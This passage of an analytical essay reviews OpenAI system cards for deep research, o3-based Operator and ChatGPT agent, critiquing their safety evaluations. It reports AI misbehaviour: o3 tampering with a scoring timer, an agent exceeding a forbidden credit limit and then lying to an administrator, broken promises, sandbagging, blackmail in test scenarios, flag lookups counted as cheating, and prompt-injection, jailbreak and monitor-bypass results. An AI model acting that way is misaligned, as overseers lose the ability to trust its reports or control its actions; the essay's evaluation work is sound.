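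OpenAI's hallucination test, PersonQA, could not have settled this, because it asks for facts about people, and a model can get those right and still invent a tool. Deep research answered 86% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 13%, against 20% for o1 and 30% for GPT-4o. Its true rate was probably lower, because some of the answers marked wrong were more up to date than the test.

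OpenAI already had a better method, the deception monitor from the o1 card, which had caught invented references. Most of deep research's value lies in its references, but OpenAI does not report running the monitor on the deep research model. Customers could not check the model's reasoning themselves, because they saw only summaries written by a second model, a specially prompted o3-mini. OpenAI tested that second model for harmful content but does not mention testing whether its summaries were accurate.

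One result in the bias section also bears on the model's honesty. BBQ, a test for stereotyping, includes ambiguous questions to which the right answer is "unknown". Deep research answered 63% of these correctly, the same as o1-preview, while GPT-4o and o1 scored 97% and 96%. Deep research often chose a specific answer when it should have answered "unknown", which fits OpenAI's admission at launch that it often failed to convey its uncertainty. The scores also suggest that it is risky to predict a model's behavior from that of related models, since o1-preview and o1 are two versions of the same line and scored 33 points apart.

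### The Medium ratings in biology and cybersecurity

On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the pre-mitigation model scored above 20% in every category, while the post-mitigation model scored 0% because it had learned to refuse. These refusals don't show that the launched model had lost the knowledge. OpenAI rated the model Medium for biological risk because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. It added that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would mean a High rating.

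Deep research was also the first model that OpenAI rated Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI based the rating on more than 100 "capture the flag" exercises, where a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to obtain a secret string, the flag. OpenAI ran each exercise 16 times and reported whether the model could solve it at least once in 12 attempts. It did this both with and without browsing. It then read the runs with browsing and found many in which the model had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a solution published online. OpenAI calls this contamination and recalculated the single-attempt success rate without those runs.

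| Level of exercise | 12 attempts, no browsing | 12 attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing | One attempt, browsing, contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After the removal, the model did no better with browsing than without it, within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that looking things up had improved the scores but probably not the model's hacking ability.

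The last two columns can also be used to estimate how common the lookups were. If OpenAI pooled the runs at each level, at least 14% of runs on professional exercises found a hint or solution online and succeeded, which is about half of the successes at that level. The share of successes was about the same at university level and around 15% at high-school level.

Allowing 12 attempts makes the distortion worse, because the model needs to find the solution through search only once. A model with a 10% chance of finding it on each attempt has about a 72% chance of finding it at least once in 12. OpenAI could not correct the 12-attempt figures because some exercises no longer had 12 clean runs. The Medium rating still holds, because the model met the Medium threshold without browsing and stayed below High even with the contaminated runs included.

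### Contamination as a fault and as a habit

OpenAI was right to treat the lookups as a measurement fault when rating the model's risk. The exercises are meant to measure skill at breaking into systems, and a model that copies the flag from a blog shows only that it can search. It could not do the same with a real company's network, because nobody will have published a walkthrough for it.

Other evaluators have found the same problem. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave an existing hacking agent web search and confirmed that reused exercises are open to both contamination and cheating. They propose testing agents in live competitions instead. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) recommends filtering the sources an agent can reach and asks developers to report the filters along with their scores. OpenAI had already done some of this at launch. In a footnote to its results on GAIA,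 a benchmark of real-world questions, it disclosed that the answers had leaked widely and that it had blocked several websites.

The same runs can be read as evidence about the model's disposition. The model was supposed to break into a system, but in many runs it took the flag from someone else's write-up. Two government bodies count this sort of thing as cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) divides cheating into exploiting a flaw in the scoring and "solution contamination", which includes searching for flags and walkthroughs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, and CyberScoop reports that this includes searching the internet for solutions.

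There is a good defence of the model, though. OpenAI had given it a browser and rewarded it in training for finding answers on the web, and the card mentions no instruction against looking for published solutions. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI treats looking things up as a strength. Browsing raised the model's score on 350 unpublished questions about problems in virology experiments, and OpenAI accepted the gain as genuine because the answers were not online. Under AISI's definition, the lookups were cheating only if they were out of scope, and OpenAI doesn't report telling the model what the scope was.

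OpenAI's way of sorting the runs suits a measure of capability, but it makes the figures hard to use for other purposes. OpenAI counts a run as contaminated if the model came across part of a solution without looking for one, but not if the model searched for the solution and found a write-up of a different exercise. Someone studying disposition would sort these two cases the other way round, because they would care about what the model was trying to do. The 14% is therefore not an estimate of how often deep research tried to cheat, which could be higher or lower.

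Other models have sometimes solved test tasks with answers from the internet. On 40 exercises from the Cybench benchmark, CAISI found one such case for the released o3, three for GPT-5 and none for any other model it tested. The comparison with deep research is loose, because those models reached the internet through coding tools, whereas deep research had a browser and long training in using it. AISI later measured several kinds of cheating in newer models and found rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI found no clear link with capability and attributed much of the difference to how developers had trained the models. It also cautioned that "cheating" need not mean an intent to deceive. If training matters that much, deep research could easily differ from its parent model in how often it cheats, since it was trained for months on web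 searches.

A small change to OpenAI's test would have distinguished the two readings. OpenAI could have left the browser on, told the model not to look for published solutions, and recorded how often it looked anyway and whether it admitted where the flag came from. OpenAI planned to block websites that contain answers, build classifiers to estimate the effect of contamination, and write new exercises that have never been online. These steps will measure skill better, but they can't show whether the model would misbehave given the opportunity, because they remove the opportunity.

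### Persuasion and autonomy

The persuasion section of the card contains the only test that OpenAI describes as measuring deception. In MakeMeSay, the tested model receives a codeword and has to get GPT-4o, playing a human, to say it without becoming suspicious. Deep research won 24% of these games, worse than GPT-4o and far below o3-mini, which won 62%. In a similar game, MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to persuade GPT-4o to hand over some of its $100, and deep research succeeded 36% of the time.

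Both games measure how well a model deceives when instructed to, not whether it does so unasked. The third test, ChangeMyView, involves no deception, only arguing for an assigned view. Human raters compare the model's arguments with those of Reddit users, and deep research was more persuasive than about 80 to 90% of the human responses.

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for persuasion and argued that it was too slow, costly and wordy to attract anyone planning a mass campaign. It also said it was rethinking its approach to persuasion, and two months later it dropped the category from the Preparedness Framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that downgrading deception was a mistake. Another safety researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably deal with the problem through its terms of service, since persuasion is hard to assess before release. Both were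 discussing people who use AI to deceive the public. The persuasion tests had never covered the separate question of whether a model deceives the person it is working for.

The autonomy tests all measure whether the model can complete tasks it is instructed to do. The Medium rating is based mainly on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real faults in open-source software. Deep research solved 68% of the tasks, 20 percentage points more than o1. It won at least a bronze medal in 11% of the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench and completed slightly under half of a set of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI also tested steps that a model would need to take to acquire resources and run copies of itself, and deep research did much better on these than o1.

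Several of these tests could have shown more. OpenAI sensibly hid the checks for its coding tasks from the model, but it doesn't report how often, if ever, the model tried to find or tamper with them. It also doesn't say whether the model ever claimed to have fixed something it hadn't. Browsing did not improve scores on the published coding benchmarks, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had not been looking up solutions. But the model may have searched for them and found nothing useful.

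The card includes no tests for sabotage by the model, such as deliberately spoiling a task or weakening its own controls. It mentions sabotage only as something a malicious user might want to do, in a set of nuclear questions and in plans for more realistic hacking tests. OpenAI lists among its mitigations work on "threat models" for a model that copies itself out of the company's control, which at that stage meant describing the danger. Later cards test more extensively for deception. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports tests for several deceptive behaviours, including a test that would have suited deep research well, for using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

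## Operator on o3: the addendum of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control*, the new model was available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers worldwide, and Operator remained a research preview. OpenAI published a five-page addendum to o3's system card, rather than writing a new card or adding to Operator's. The web page for OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* links to this addendum and to a similar one for the coding agent Codex.

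OpenAI reran several of its January safety tests on the new variant but relied almost entirely on its earlier tests of o3 for dangerous capabilities. The addendum is therefore the clearest example of an inherited rating, a risk level that a variant takes from its parent model.

### The argument for inheriting the rating

OpenAI sets out its reasoning in one paragraph:

1. OpenAI had tested o3 and rated it below High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.
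2. The Operator variant had "minimal additional training".
3. The variant has no native access to a coding environment or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer).
4. It scored lower than o3 on tests of biological capability.
5. It therefore remains below High.

**o3's own rating.** OpenAI (2025) had published o3's card on 16 April, so the tests were recent. o3 was below High in every category, but much closer to it in biology than in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, it solved 59% of professional-level exercises within 12 attempts, but failed both simulated network intrusions unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution as code. In AI self-improvement, it could reproduce 44% of a set of code changes by OpenAI staff, but scored only 18% on replicating research papers. In biology, OpenAI repeated its warning from the deep research card about helping novices,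 and expected its models to cross the High threshold soon.

The new rating scale also groups Low and Medium together as "below High", which hides any change between them. In January OpenAI rated Operator Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and in February it rated deep research, another variant of o3, Medium. On the old scale the new Operator would probably have moved from Low to Medium.

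OpenAI does not say how much additional training the o3 variant used in Operator received. It says the training included data on when to confirm or refuse and on following its policies, but not whether it included anything else. The January model had needed special training to work a screen. OpenAI does not explain whether o3 could already do this or the variant learned it afterwards, and it does not list operating a computer by mouse and keyboard among o3's tools. If the variant learned this later, the tests of o3 may not have covered it.

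OpenAI had warned in the o3 card that its results were a lower bound, and that more fine-tuning or different software around the model could reveal greater capabilities. The Operator version had both, but OpenAI reports no new results for the two tests it had adapted for Operator in January, one on biological tools and one on autonomy. Many of the old model's failures on those tests came from misreading the screen, so a model that reads screens more accurately might do better.

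OpenAI's point that Operator has no terminal has some force for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI gave o3 command-line tools in many of those tests, and a model without them would probably do worse. But OpenAI says only that Operator lacks "native" access to a terminal, and some websites let visitors run code in the browser. One of OpenAI's January tasks used such a site, and the GPT-4o version of Operator completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI does not mention blocking these sites.

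The lack of a terminal is also a limit of the product, not of the model. If OpenAI offered the same o3 variant to outside developers, they could connect it to a terminal themselves. OpenAI avoided this in May 2025 by keeping the API version of Operator's model on GPT-4o.

OpenAI reports lower scores in biology but does not give the scores, name the tests or specify which version of the Operator variant it used. The version matters because, as with deep research, the launch version of o3 refused questions about planning a biological threat that the helpful-only version would answer. If OpenAI tested the launch version of the Operator variant, a low score might only show that the model refused. A low score from a helpful-only version would be much better evidence that the model lacked the capability.

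Biology was the sensible category to check because o3 was closest to the threshold there. OpenAI reports no new capability tests in the other two categories. Its list of Operator's protections also omits the monitor it had built for o3, which can block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry. That monitor had caught all but 4 of 309 unsafe conversations from a red-teaming campaign.

The conclusion is probably still right. Nothing in the addendum suggests that a little safety training would make the variant better at hacking than o3 with all its tools. The argument is weakest in biology, where the margin was small and the only new evidence is one sentence that gives no figures.

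### What OpenAI had reported about o3's behaviour

The o3 card also includes findings from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini. According to OpenAI's summary, METR caught o3 attempting reward hacking in roughly 1% of task attempts, though the rate varied widely by task. On one task, which was to speed up a piece of code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by making the timer record an implausibly short run.

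METR counted successful hacks as failures when it estimated o3's capability. That is reasonable, but the estimate alone doesn't show how often o3 cheated. METR also warned that a model might deliberately hide its abilities in tests (sandbagging). It saw no sign of this in o3's outputs but said that outputs alone would not necessarily reveal it.

Apollo Research tested o3 and o4-mini for scheming, again with a strong nudge to follow a given goal. Both scored lower than o1 but still sometimes deceived people in tasks that resembled ordinary use. In one example, an agent had 100 computing credits for an urgent job that needed more, and it had been told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about this, it said it had kept to the original limit, and it made up another explanation for the job's success. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain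 tool in exchange for administrator rights, then used the tool anyway when it helped.

Apollo thought catastrophic harm from scheming was unlikely and called these cases relatively harmless, but wanted everyday users to know that the models' statements and actions could differ. This was especially relevant to Operator's users, because a shopping errand normally involves a spending limit and a promise not to use the saved credit card.

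The card doesn't show how common this was. In an appendix to the current web version, OpenAI says that Apollo's detailed results on strategic deception are still private. OpenAI also reports there that o3 sometimes sandbagged even when its instructions contained no goal, which makes the nudging a less complete explanation. Apollo also found o3 much better than o4-mini at sabotaging other AI models, with average scores of 0.58 and 0.17. The models were told to commit sabotage, and Apollo noted that the tests measured ability rather than propensity.

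A later outside test was more favourable to o3. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic staff ran alignment tests on o3, GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues judged o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models (*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). GPT-4o was more willing than o3 to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, so moving Operator from GPT-4o to o3 may have given it a safer underlying model.

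The good result has limits. Bowman and colleagues published no scores for deception because their automated tester struggled to run those scenarios properly. In separate artificial scenarios, which they had to modify for o3, the model resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples. They tested models through the API and deliberately did not study products such as Operator.

OpenAI does not mention o3's reward hacking or deception in the addendum. The word "deceptive" appears once, in a line about monitoring people who use Operator for fraud. OpenAI refers readers to the main card for o3's capability ratings, which gives an Operator customer no particular reason to look there for cases of o3 breaking promises. OpenAI could reply that anyone who reads an addendum should also read the main card.

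### Whether dispositions carry over

The argument about capability only has to establish an upper limit. If o3 cannot do something with a full set of tools, a lightly retrained version with fewer tools probably cannot do it either. A parent model's record of honesty does not set a similar limit, because further training can make a model more or less honest.

The small amount of training is also less reassuring here, because training too light to teach a model biology may still be enough to change its habits. OpenAI relied on this when it used the "minimal" training to teach the variant when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse.

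OpenAI also lists "baseline safety training inherited from the o3 family" among Operator's protections. If o3's good behavior carries over to Operator, its false reports and cheating presumably do too, and the addendum should have warned users about them, but it doesn't. If o3's behavior doesn't reliably carry over, OpenAI needed to test the Operator variant for both the good and the bad, and the addendum contains no such tests.

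OpenAI's refusal results show that some behaviour did carry over. In 12 of 13 categories of harmful requests, the variant's rate of safe responses was within one percentage point of o3's. The exception was a category of personal data called "semi-restricted", where the rate fell from 100% to 92%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were 30, as in one category of the o3 card, the difference would be two or three answers.

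Other behaviours may carry over less well. The o3 card makes it possible to compare deep research with the released o3, which OpenAI had not done in the deep research card:

| Test | Released o3 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to ambiguous BBQ questions, where the right answer is "unknown" | 94% | 63% |
| Hallucination rate on PersonQA | 33% | 13% |

Deep research was much worse than o3 at admitting that it could not know something, but it made up fewer facts about people. The comparison is rough, because deep research started from an early version of o3 and could look people up on the web. Even so, predicting either model's results from the other's would have been badly wrong on both tests. Refusals may transfer better because OpenAI trains them directly in every model.

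A new setting can change a model's behaviour even without new training. In Anthropic's tests, o3 made clear errors with its tools in about 6% of transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then stopping before it did. Bowman and colleagues attributed these errors to their text-only set-up, which was unfamiliar to o3. Operator's loop of screenshots and clicks also differs from the settings in which METR and Apollo tested o3.

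OpenAI could have given the variant ordinary errands with a spending limit, compared its actions with its final report, and read its reasoning. In a section added to the o3 card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that monitors given a model's chain of thought are substantially more informative than those given only its actions. It also found that o3 could rarely follow instructions about how to word its reasoning, and succeeded only about 1% of the time when the chains were long. This suggests that o3 would have had difficulty hiding a plan in its reasoning on request.

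### Results for the product

OpenAI trained the new variant on product-specific risks with the same data and techniques as the old one, and reran some of the same tests.

| Test | GPT-4o version | o3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall | 92% | 94% |
| Susceptibility to prompt injection | 23% | 20% |
| Refusal of illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refusal of prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
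| Refusal to search for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal of harmless agent tasks (over-refusal) | 30% | 13% |

The clearest improvement was in over-refusal. The new model refused more of the harmful tasks and fewer of the harmless ones, so it had become better at telling them apart rather than just more cautious.

OpenAI describes the results as matching or exceeding the old model's. For confirmations and prompt injection, "matching" is more accurate because the gains are small. If OpenAI used all 607 tasks from January, the gain of two percentage points in confirmation recall is about 12 tasks, which could be chance. With 31 prompt-injection scenarios, the fall from 23% to 20% is about one scenario.

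The new model asked for confirmation in every financial transaction in the test set. If it did the same outside the test, it would have given the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler a chance to stop Operator from spending $31 on eggs. OpenAI doesn't say how many transactions there were. An even split of the 607 tasks over their 20 categories would give about 30, and a model that fails to ask almost 10% of the time in the long run could still get a perfect score on 30 tasks.

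OpenAI left the prompt-injection monitor unchanged and called it the primary layer of defence. Inheritance makes more sense for the monitor than for the model, because the monitor looks for attacks on the screen, and a malicious page looks much the same whichever agent opens it. But the user's protection depends on both the monitor and the model, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the new agent would ignore the one attack that the monitor missed in January.

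OpenAI manually reviewed nine scenarios for leaks of private data and found "a low level of residual risk", but gave no count of leaks. Even if there were none, nine scenarios are too few to rule out a leak rate as high as 28%. OpenAI also did not repeat its January count of mistakes on ordinary tasks, although the new model might make fewer or different ones.

### The StrongREJECT discrepancy

The addendum lists a StrongREJECT score of 0.37 for the old Operator, but OpenAI reported 0.66 for it in January. The 0.37 is almost certainly plain GPT-4o's score, copied into the wrong column. The addendum lists 0.97 for both o3 and the new o3-based Operator.

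OpenAI had since changed the measure from safety against the most effective jailbreaks to the share of all responses that were not unsafe. This change cannot reasonably explain the lower number, because a model should do better across all attacks than against the most effective ones. Operator's score should therefore have risen from 0.66. GPT-4o's score did rise, with OpenAI reporting in the deep research card that the model responded safely in 89% of StrongREJECT cases.

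The old Operator would probably have scored about 0.9 or higher on the May measure. The apparent gain from 0.37 to 0.97, by far the largest in the addendum, would then shrink to a few points. OpenAI had not added a correction to the addendum's web page by June 2026.

### The old model in the API

Four months after Operator's launch, OpenAI still supplied the GPT-4o version of Operator's model to developers through the API, although it could no longer run some of its newer safety tests on that version. It left the older model's result blank for one new test on personal data and explained in a footnote that its testing infrastructure had changed to support models based on o3. Developers could connect the older model to an entire computer, while the o3 version ran only in Operator's browser.

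## ChatGPT agent: the system card of July 2025

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent and published a full system card the same day. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports capability tests of the new model, whereas in May Operator had inherited o3's ratings. For the first time, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology. The company's case for release therefore depended on its protections working, and it published more about testing them than it had for Operator or deep research. It reported no test for unprompted misalignment, although an outside tester came across a case of it.

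### Four sets of tools in one agent

Operator could use websites but was poor at long analysis, while deep research could write reports but could not log in to websites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), customers often gave Operator work that suited deep research better. ChatGPT agent has a text browser for reading pages quickly, a visual browser like Operator's, a terminal for running code, and connectors for reading from apps such as Gmail and Google Drive. The tools share one virtual computer, so the agent can download a spreadsheet from a website, process it in the terminal and check the result on screen.

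OpenAI describes the model as new and in the same family as o3. It doesn't say which checkpoint the model started from and mentions training only in connection with safety behaviours, so readers can't tell whether the model is a light revision of the one in o3-based Operator or differs from it more substantially.

In May, OpenAI argued that Operator stayed below High partly because it had no terminal. ChatGPT agent has one, so OpenAI restricted what it could fetch from the internet to images and certain datasets, such as official government data. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that attackers could not use planted instructions to extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user.

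Even with these limits, a single session can combine a stranger's web page with the user's email and a shop where the user is logged in. OpenAI conceded that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher". ChatGPT agent also had more users than Operator, which had been for Pro subscribers, because it went to Plus and Team subscribers within days.

### Why OpenAI chose the High rating

OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High capability. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the High threshold and each new one improved a little, so a series of small improvements could cross the threshold without any of them looking important.

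The test results fit that description. With its refusals removed, the agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions that OpenAI had also given deep research. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the median PhD scientist's score of 42%.

The clearest gain appeared in tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that evaluated the agent for OpenAI. SecureBio picked ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in 20, so the result is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a gain. SecureBio judged the agent roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that require combining many sources.

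In two of SecureBio's other tests, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches partway through the work and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3. These results may come from a configuration that no customer ever used.

OpenAI also gave seven biosafety experts a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would be most helpful to people with laboratory experience, because beginners would lack practical skills and the model still made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

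Before the launch, Zach Stein-Perlman of the AI Lab Watch blog objected in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI called its models "on the cusp" of High without explaining how it had reached that conclusion or what results would change its mind. The cumulative argument doesn't fix this, since it sets no score at which a model becomes High. But here OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of caution. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune.

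In cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold. OpenAI had replaced many of its hacking exercises with harder ones, so it ran o3 again on the new set. It compared the models without giving them browsing, to keep them from looking up solutions.

OpenAI could still argue that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous in these two categories, but it needed a different argument for biology. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from later that summer, distinguishes between showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. AI companies had relied on the first argument until May 2025. If ChatGPT agent can help a novice, a weak monitor is a reason not to release it.

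### How the model behaved without the safeguards

The agent handled harmful requests in conversation clearly better than o3. OpenAI used a new set of multi-turn conversations, modelled on real use and chosen to be difficult, and the agent gave a higher share of safe responses than o3 in all 11 categories. The simple average of unsafe responses across the categories was 10.0%, down from 17.7% for o3. The largest improvement was for threatening hate, where safe responses rose from 75% to 89%. The agent still failed in about one in five of the conversations about threatening harassment. The two models were about equal on known jailbreaks.

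For behaviours specific to agents, OpenAI compared the new model with both versions of Operator:

| Test of the model alone | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant planted instructions (visual browser) | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
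| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Confirmation recall | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

ChatGPT agent did better than o3-based Operator in the first row and worse in the other four, though two of those four differences are small. The drop in resistance to fetching and leaking private data, which OpenAI calls active data exfiltration, is larger. These attacks succeeded in 33% of cases, up from 25% for Operator. This is also the danger that ChatGPT agent increases most, because an agent with access to a mailbox and a cloud drive has much more to fetch than Operator had.

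OpenAI does not give the number of scenarios, but the three percentages in that row exactly match 7, 8 and 9 successes out of 12. A larger set could produce the same percentages, so 12 is only a guess. If it is right, the regression amounts to one scenario and could easily be chance, and the 33% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 65%. Either way, the new model showed no improvement over its predecessor on the attack that matters most to someone who connects their email.

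In a fourth prompt-injection test, the agent resisted 99.5% of synthetic attacks on its text browser. As far as OpenAI's descriptions show, all four tests put the hostile content in a browser. OpenAI reports no separate result for attacks that arrive through a connector, such as instructions in an email the agent reads from Gmail.

The drop in refusals of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, is harder to dismiss. ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of them, compared with 2% for o3-based Operator, and the GPT-4o version of Operator also did better than ChatGPT agent. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop. The agent may have become more willing to do financial work, but readers can't check this because OpenAI did not repeat its May test of how often the model refuses harmless agent tasks.

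If the agent failed to refuse an account transfer, the user would usually notice. The agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in OpenAI's test, and watch mode covers banking sites. But OpenAI prohibited account transfers because it considered them too risky even with the user's approval, and when the model fails to refuse one, the remaining protection is the user's attention.

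All these comparisons come from one card, so they are easier to trust than comparisons between cards. For example, the July confirmation recall figures for both versions of Operator are one to two points below those OpenAI published in May. Remeasuring an unchanged model can evidently change its score by about as much as the models differ from each other. OpenAI adds that 91.0% understates the new agent's recall, because many of the failures were grading errors.

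In tests of the most serious actions, the agent asked before all financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. A score of 99.9% requires more than 660 cases, so the result for messages is solid. OpenAI also ran 8 manual tests for accidental sharing of sensitive data and 10 for decisions about matters such as housing or credit. The agent passed them all, but passing 8 out of 8 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

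The agent was also somewhat less accurate than o3 when both could browse. Its hallucination rate on PersonQA was 4.3%, against 2.4% for o3, and on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, it was 7.9% against 4.6%. OpenAI found that for some of the SimpleQA "errors", the agent had researched more thoroughly than the people who wrote the answers, but it doesn't offer this explanation for PersonQA. Without browsing, o3's rate on PersonQA had been 33%, so browsing probably explains much of the gap between o3 and deep research on that test.

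### Protections against biological misuse

OpenAI expected a would-be attacker to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, because making a biological weapon takes many steps. OpenAI and outside experts identified the steps where a model's help would matter most. OpenAI then sorted biological content into three classes: help with weapons, detailed help with dual-use research (research that could also be used to make weapons), and general scientific explanation.

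The model is the first layer of protection. OpenAI trained it to refuse all requests in the weapons class and to keep its answers on dual-use research too general to act on. Two monitors examine the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. The first, a fast classifier, checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the second, a slower reasoning model, decides which class the content belongs to and whether the user may see it.

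OpenAI also bans accounts that seek dangerous content and may report extreme cases to the police. It pays selected researchers to report jailbreaks, and it planned a less restricted version for vetted scientists.

OpenAI tested the model and the two monitors separately, using different material for each:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Hard prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs | 0.879 of responses safe |
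| Model training | Risky prompts resembling those from real use | 0.969 of responses safe |
| Topical classifier | Sample representing ordinary traffic | Recall 0.960 |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases | Recall 0.838 |

The monitors also raise many false alarms. About 35% of the content that the reasoning monitor flagged in its test was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms, which mostly affect biologists with legitimate questions, to catch more dangerous content.

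OpenAI compares the agent with o4-mini, which had safe-response rates of 0.779 and 0.905 on the two model tests. The agent improves on o4-mini, but o3 would have been a more useful comparison because the agent belongs to the o3 family.

### Multiplying the failure rates

OpenAI does not publish a combined failure rate for these layers. It is tempting to calculate one.

Take 1,000 hard prompts like those from the expert red teamers. The model responds unsafely to 12.1% of them, or 121. The topical classifier recognises 96% of these responses as biology and passes about 116 to the reasoning monitor, which catches 83.8%, or about 97. The remaining 24 reach the user. Written as a formula:

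(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024

The layers together would then fail about 2.4% of the time. The second bracket combines the two recall figures because content has to pass through the classifier before the monitor can evaluate it.

This calculation is valid only if the monitors are as good at catching the responses that got past the model as they are at catching everything else, and they may well be worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts come from very skilled attackers, who get past the model 70% of the time and past the monitors 80% of the time. For OpenAI's overall averages to hold, the other 900 prompts would have to get past the model about 6% of the time and past the monitors about 13% of the time. The skilled attackers would then succeed with 56 prompts and everyone else with about 7, for a combined failure rate of about 6% with the same published figures.

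OpenAI's averages are compatible with any rate from 0%, if the monitors catch everything that gets past the model, to 12.1%, if they miss all of it.

The layers were also tested on different prompts: the model on prompts from experts, the classifier on ordinary traffic, and the reasoning monitor on a set that included jailbreaks its earlier version had missed. The classifier's measured recall therefore probably overstates its recall on deliberate attacks, while the reasoning monitor's may understate its recall on typical ones. Replacing 0.879 with 0.969, the model's result on prompts closer to real use, reduces the estimate from 2.4% to 0.6%. The useful figure would be the share of complete attacks that produced dangerous content in the finished product, and measuring it requires testing all the layers together on the same attacks.

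Even an accurate rate per prompt would not establish the overall risk, because OpenAI expects attackers to persist. At a 2.4% chance per attempt, 29 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. One dangerous answer would still leave the attacker far from having a weapon, and OpenAI hopes to ban the account before it gets many more. Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would help much, since an attacker can open new accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against banned users who return under another name, but it published no results for them. It did run two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and its staff found and banned all the active testers.

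### What outside testers found

OpenAI had sixteen red teamers with relevant PhDs attack several layers at once, using an early version of the product with its monitors running. They submitted 179 sets of conversations for review, and 16 of these contained content that exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it fixed each problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't report how many attempts the testers made, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

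The UK's AISI looked for universal attacks, which are single methods that work for many different dangerous requests. Over four rounds, it found seven that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called this the first case its author knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. OpenAI had not yet shared the updated system with AISI for further testing when it published the card, so no outside check of the fixes had been reported.

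OpenAI gave more detail in September, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). AISI had submitted more than a dozen reports over several months, covering both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Some described faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Such a fault bypasses both monitors, however high their recall in tests, and leaves only the model's own training as a defense.

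AISI had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks, including access to the monitors' reasoning and immunity from bans. By the end, it needed sophisticated methods to find new universal attacks, and it set off many moderation flags while developing them. Those flags would probably have got an ordinary user banned. AISI thought the protections had become substantially stronger.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses. Each defeated some layers of protection but not all, which is what a layered system should achieve. FAR.AI warned that the protections relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring could get past much of the system. It still found the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

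Nikki Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the protections in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. She wrote that it would become clear only in practice how well the protections resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI responds to attackers.

### The novice study

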